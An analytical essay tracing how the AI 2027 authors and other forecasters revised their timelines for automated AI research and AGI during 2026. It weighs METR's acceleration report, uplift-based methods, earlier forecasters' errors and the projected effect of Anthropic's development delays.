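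The story's political predictions were less accurate in 2026. By August, as far as the authors could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or sent most of its new chips to one site. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase at all. They considered leaving this prediction out because public concern doesn't speed up AI progress.

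At 65% of the story's pace, the events it places at the start of 2027, 21 months in, would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027. The takeoff would then last until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that the story, which ran about 50% too fast in 2025, will overstate the speed of an intelligence explosion by the same proportion, and that assumption can't be tested with the 2025 data.

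### Revisions in 2026

The table shows the main forecasts, including each author's adjustments to the model. TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the team now means by AGI. SAR stands for superhuman AI researcher.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 |
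| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | AC | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The April revision was mostly a response to events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in annual revenue nine months after its release.

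Kokotajlo also made a more subjective change. He had thought that an AC would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. If the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every four months, this change brings the AC forward by about six months. Nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

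In August the team therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the gain 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

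Even a large error in the estimate of current uplift changes the forecast fairly little. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the AC would arrive about a year later, in mid-2029. Errors in the doubling time matter more, and the data on it are poor. Anthropic's staff had reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the gain doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

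A third method extrapolated the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave nearly the same date for the AC, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the authors acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

Lifland used the same model but still forecast the AC more than two years later than Kokotajlo did. He allowed more for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data, and his 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. When a reader pointed out that the two forecasts weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Three months later, both expected a SAR in 2027.

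### Why the team chose 2027 again

Lifland and colleagues explained the change on November 10. Using METR's assessment, they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which they estimated was five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They compared several ways of dating the SAR:

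| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's measured levels of automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index adds more and more research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
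| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these forecasts extend a recent trend. The research-taste method does not assume that AI will speed up research any further. Recent progress has been so much faster than before that a straight-line extrapolation reaches the level of the best human researchers during 2027. Davidson's model gives about a year until superintelligence, but only if the software loop accelerates.

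For the last method, the team ran many simulations of the AI Futures Model with different inputs and kept only those in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median human researcher by September, which is why the SAR arrives so soon. When the team also required AI to have sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

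Some evidence supports such a high level of taste. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, and in November METR's researchers reported that none of the evaluations models had designed for them were useful. The February date is the weakest in the table because it relies on a level of judgement that AI has shown only on tasks with checkable answers.

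### How much depends on one report

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The team made that forecast less than three months earlier. It has made preliminary attempts to explain the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

When a forecaster gives an event a 4% chance and a noisy report then suggests that it happened, the report could be wrong. Suppose METR would report an acceleration this large 60% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The report should then raise the probability that the acceleration is real from 4% to only 11%. Believing METR's figure therefore requires either other good evidence for it or doubts about the old model, and the team had some of both. But if the old model was wrong about the present, its surviving simulations may not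 be reliable for forecasting 2027.

The team's estimate of how much AI speeds up research also changed suspiciously quickly. In August, the team still thought the speedup was well behind what AI 2027 had predicted, but by November they thought it was five months ahead. AI probably improved over those months, but much of the change must have come from replacing rough guesses with METR's figure.

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single source for their update, though they used others. The variety of methods makes those other sources look more independent than they are. Anthropic's staff reported their own uplift, Anthropic measured its own automation levels, and the capability index in METR's assessment used Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic is unusual, or its benchmarks exaggerate what its models can do, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. METR's evidence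 on algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks would help check this, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but reconsidered within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will soon do AI research, but doubt that this will quickly give it the data it needs to master other fields. METR didn't study that step, so its report shouldn't change their minds about it. This objection counts against the 35% to 65% for TED-AI much more than against the forecast of a SAR in 2027.

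Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but experiment compute is separate from training compute. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling experiment compute beyond its usual growth would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast if half of it comes from software. That increase could not explain a twofold acceleration alone, but it is large enough to matter because the team relies on AI having caused most of the acceleration.

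Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration all along.

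### Other forecasters' records

Forecasts other than AI 2027 have also moved closer to the present. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040 for AGI. Updated for the growth in compute and software since then, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

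Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of Cotra's error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were both close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a fourfold improvement and the actual rate a 240-fold one. Cotra had warned at the time of having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

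Cotra underestimated software progress, the input that automated research would accelerate. That error makes long forecasts that pay little attention to software hard to trust. It doesn't show that today's forecasts also underestimate software progress, since forecasters now measure it much more carefully.

Short-range forecasts have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best system to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

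Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, with the 50% time horizon reaching eight hours by late summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that this hadn't happened. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but much less than in the fast case.

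In 2026, by contrast, AI did better than expected on some software tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, however, the horizon was only a half to a third as long as on METR's. A forecast based on a single time horizon can therefore underestimate what AI can do in some kinds of work and overestimate it in others.

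Anthropic has predicted that what it calls powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, a bolder prediction than most independent forecasters have made. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges this unlikely. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise definition of the milestone and some intermediate predictions. As of August 2026, people were still involved in all of Anthropic's research and development.

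Kokotajlo put AGI around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020, but his forecasts have been unusually stable since late 2020, staying between 2027 and 2031. (The first of these, in November 2020, was for the point at which people could no longer change the outcome, which need not be the date of AGI.) Lifland's forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by April 2025. Over the long run, Lifland came round to roughly Kokotajlo's view. That counts in Kokotajlo's favour as a judge of the evidence, though neither man's AGI forecast can be checked yet.

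### The condition of no deliberate slowdown

All the recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The team made this explicit only in August 2026, when its members realised that they had been treating the possibility of a slowdown differently from one another. The newer and older rows in the table of revisions may therefore not be strictly comparable.

The assumption became less hypothetical at the end of November. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

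*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can continue their other research during those six weeks, and the postponed AI model will benefit from any better methods they find.

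Waiting periods would cause longer delays. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the takeoff, it would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to look further ahead. It finds that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because companies can keep using their previous AI, which is only slightly worse. It is still longer than the wait because a company that always works with slightly older AI falls further behind as progress accelerates. These results agree with Lifland's partly because they rely on the same model and its guesses about takeoff speed.

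Lifland and his colleagues recommend that companies go much further than Anthropic has and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Such a pause would make it impossible to check the forecast of a SAR in 2027. Anthropic's current measures would postpone a SAR by a few weeks at most, so if none is close by the end of 2027, those measures won't be the reason.
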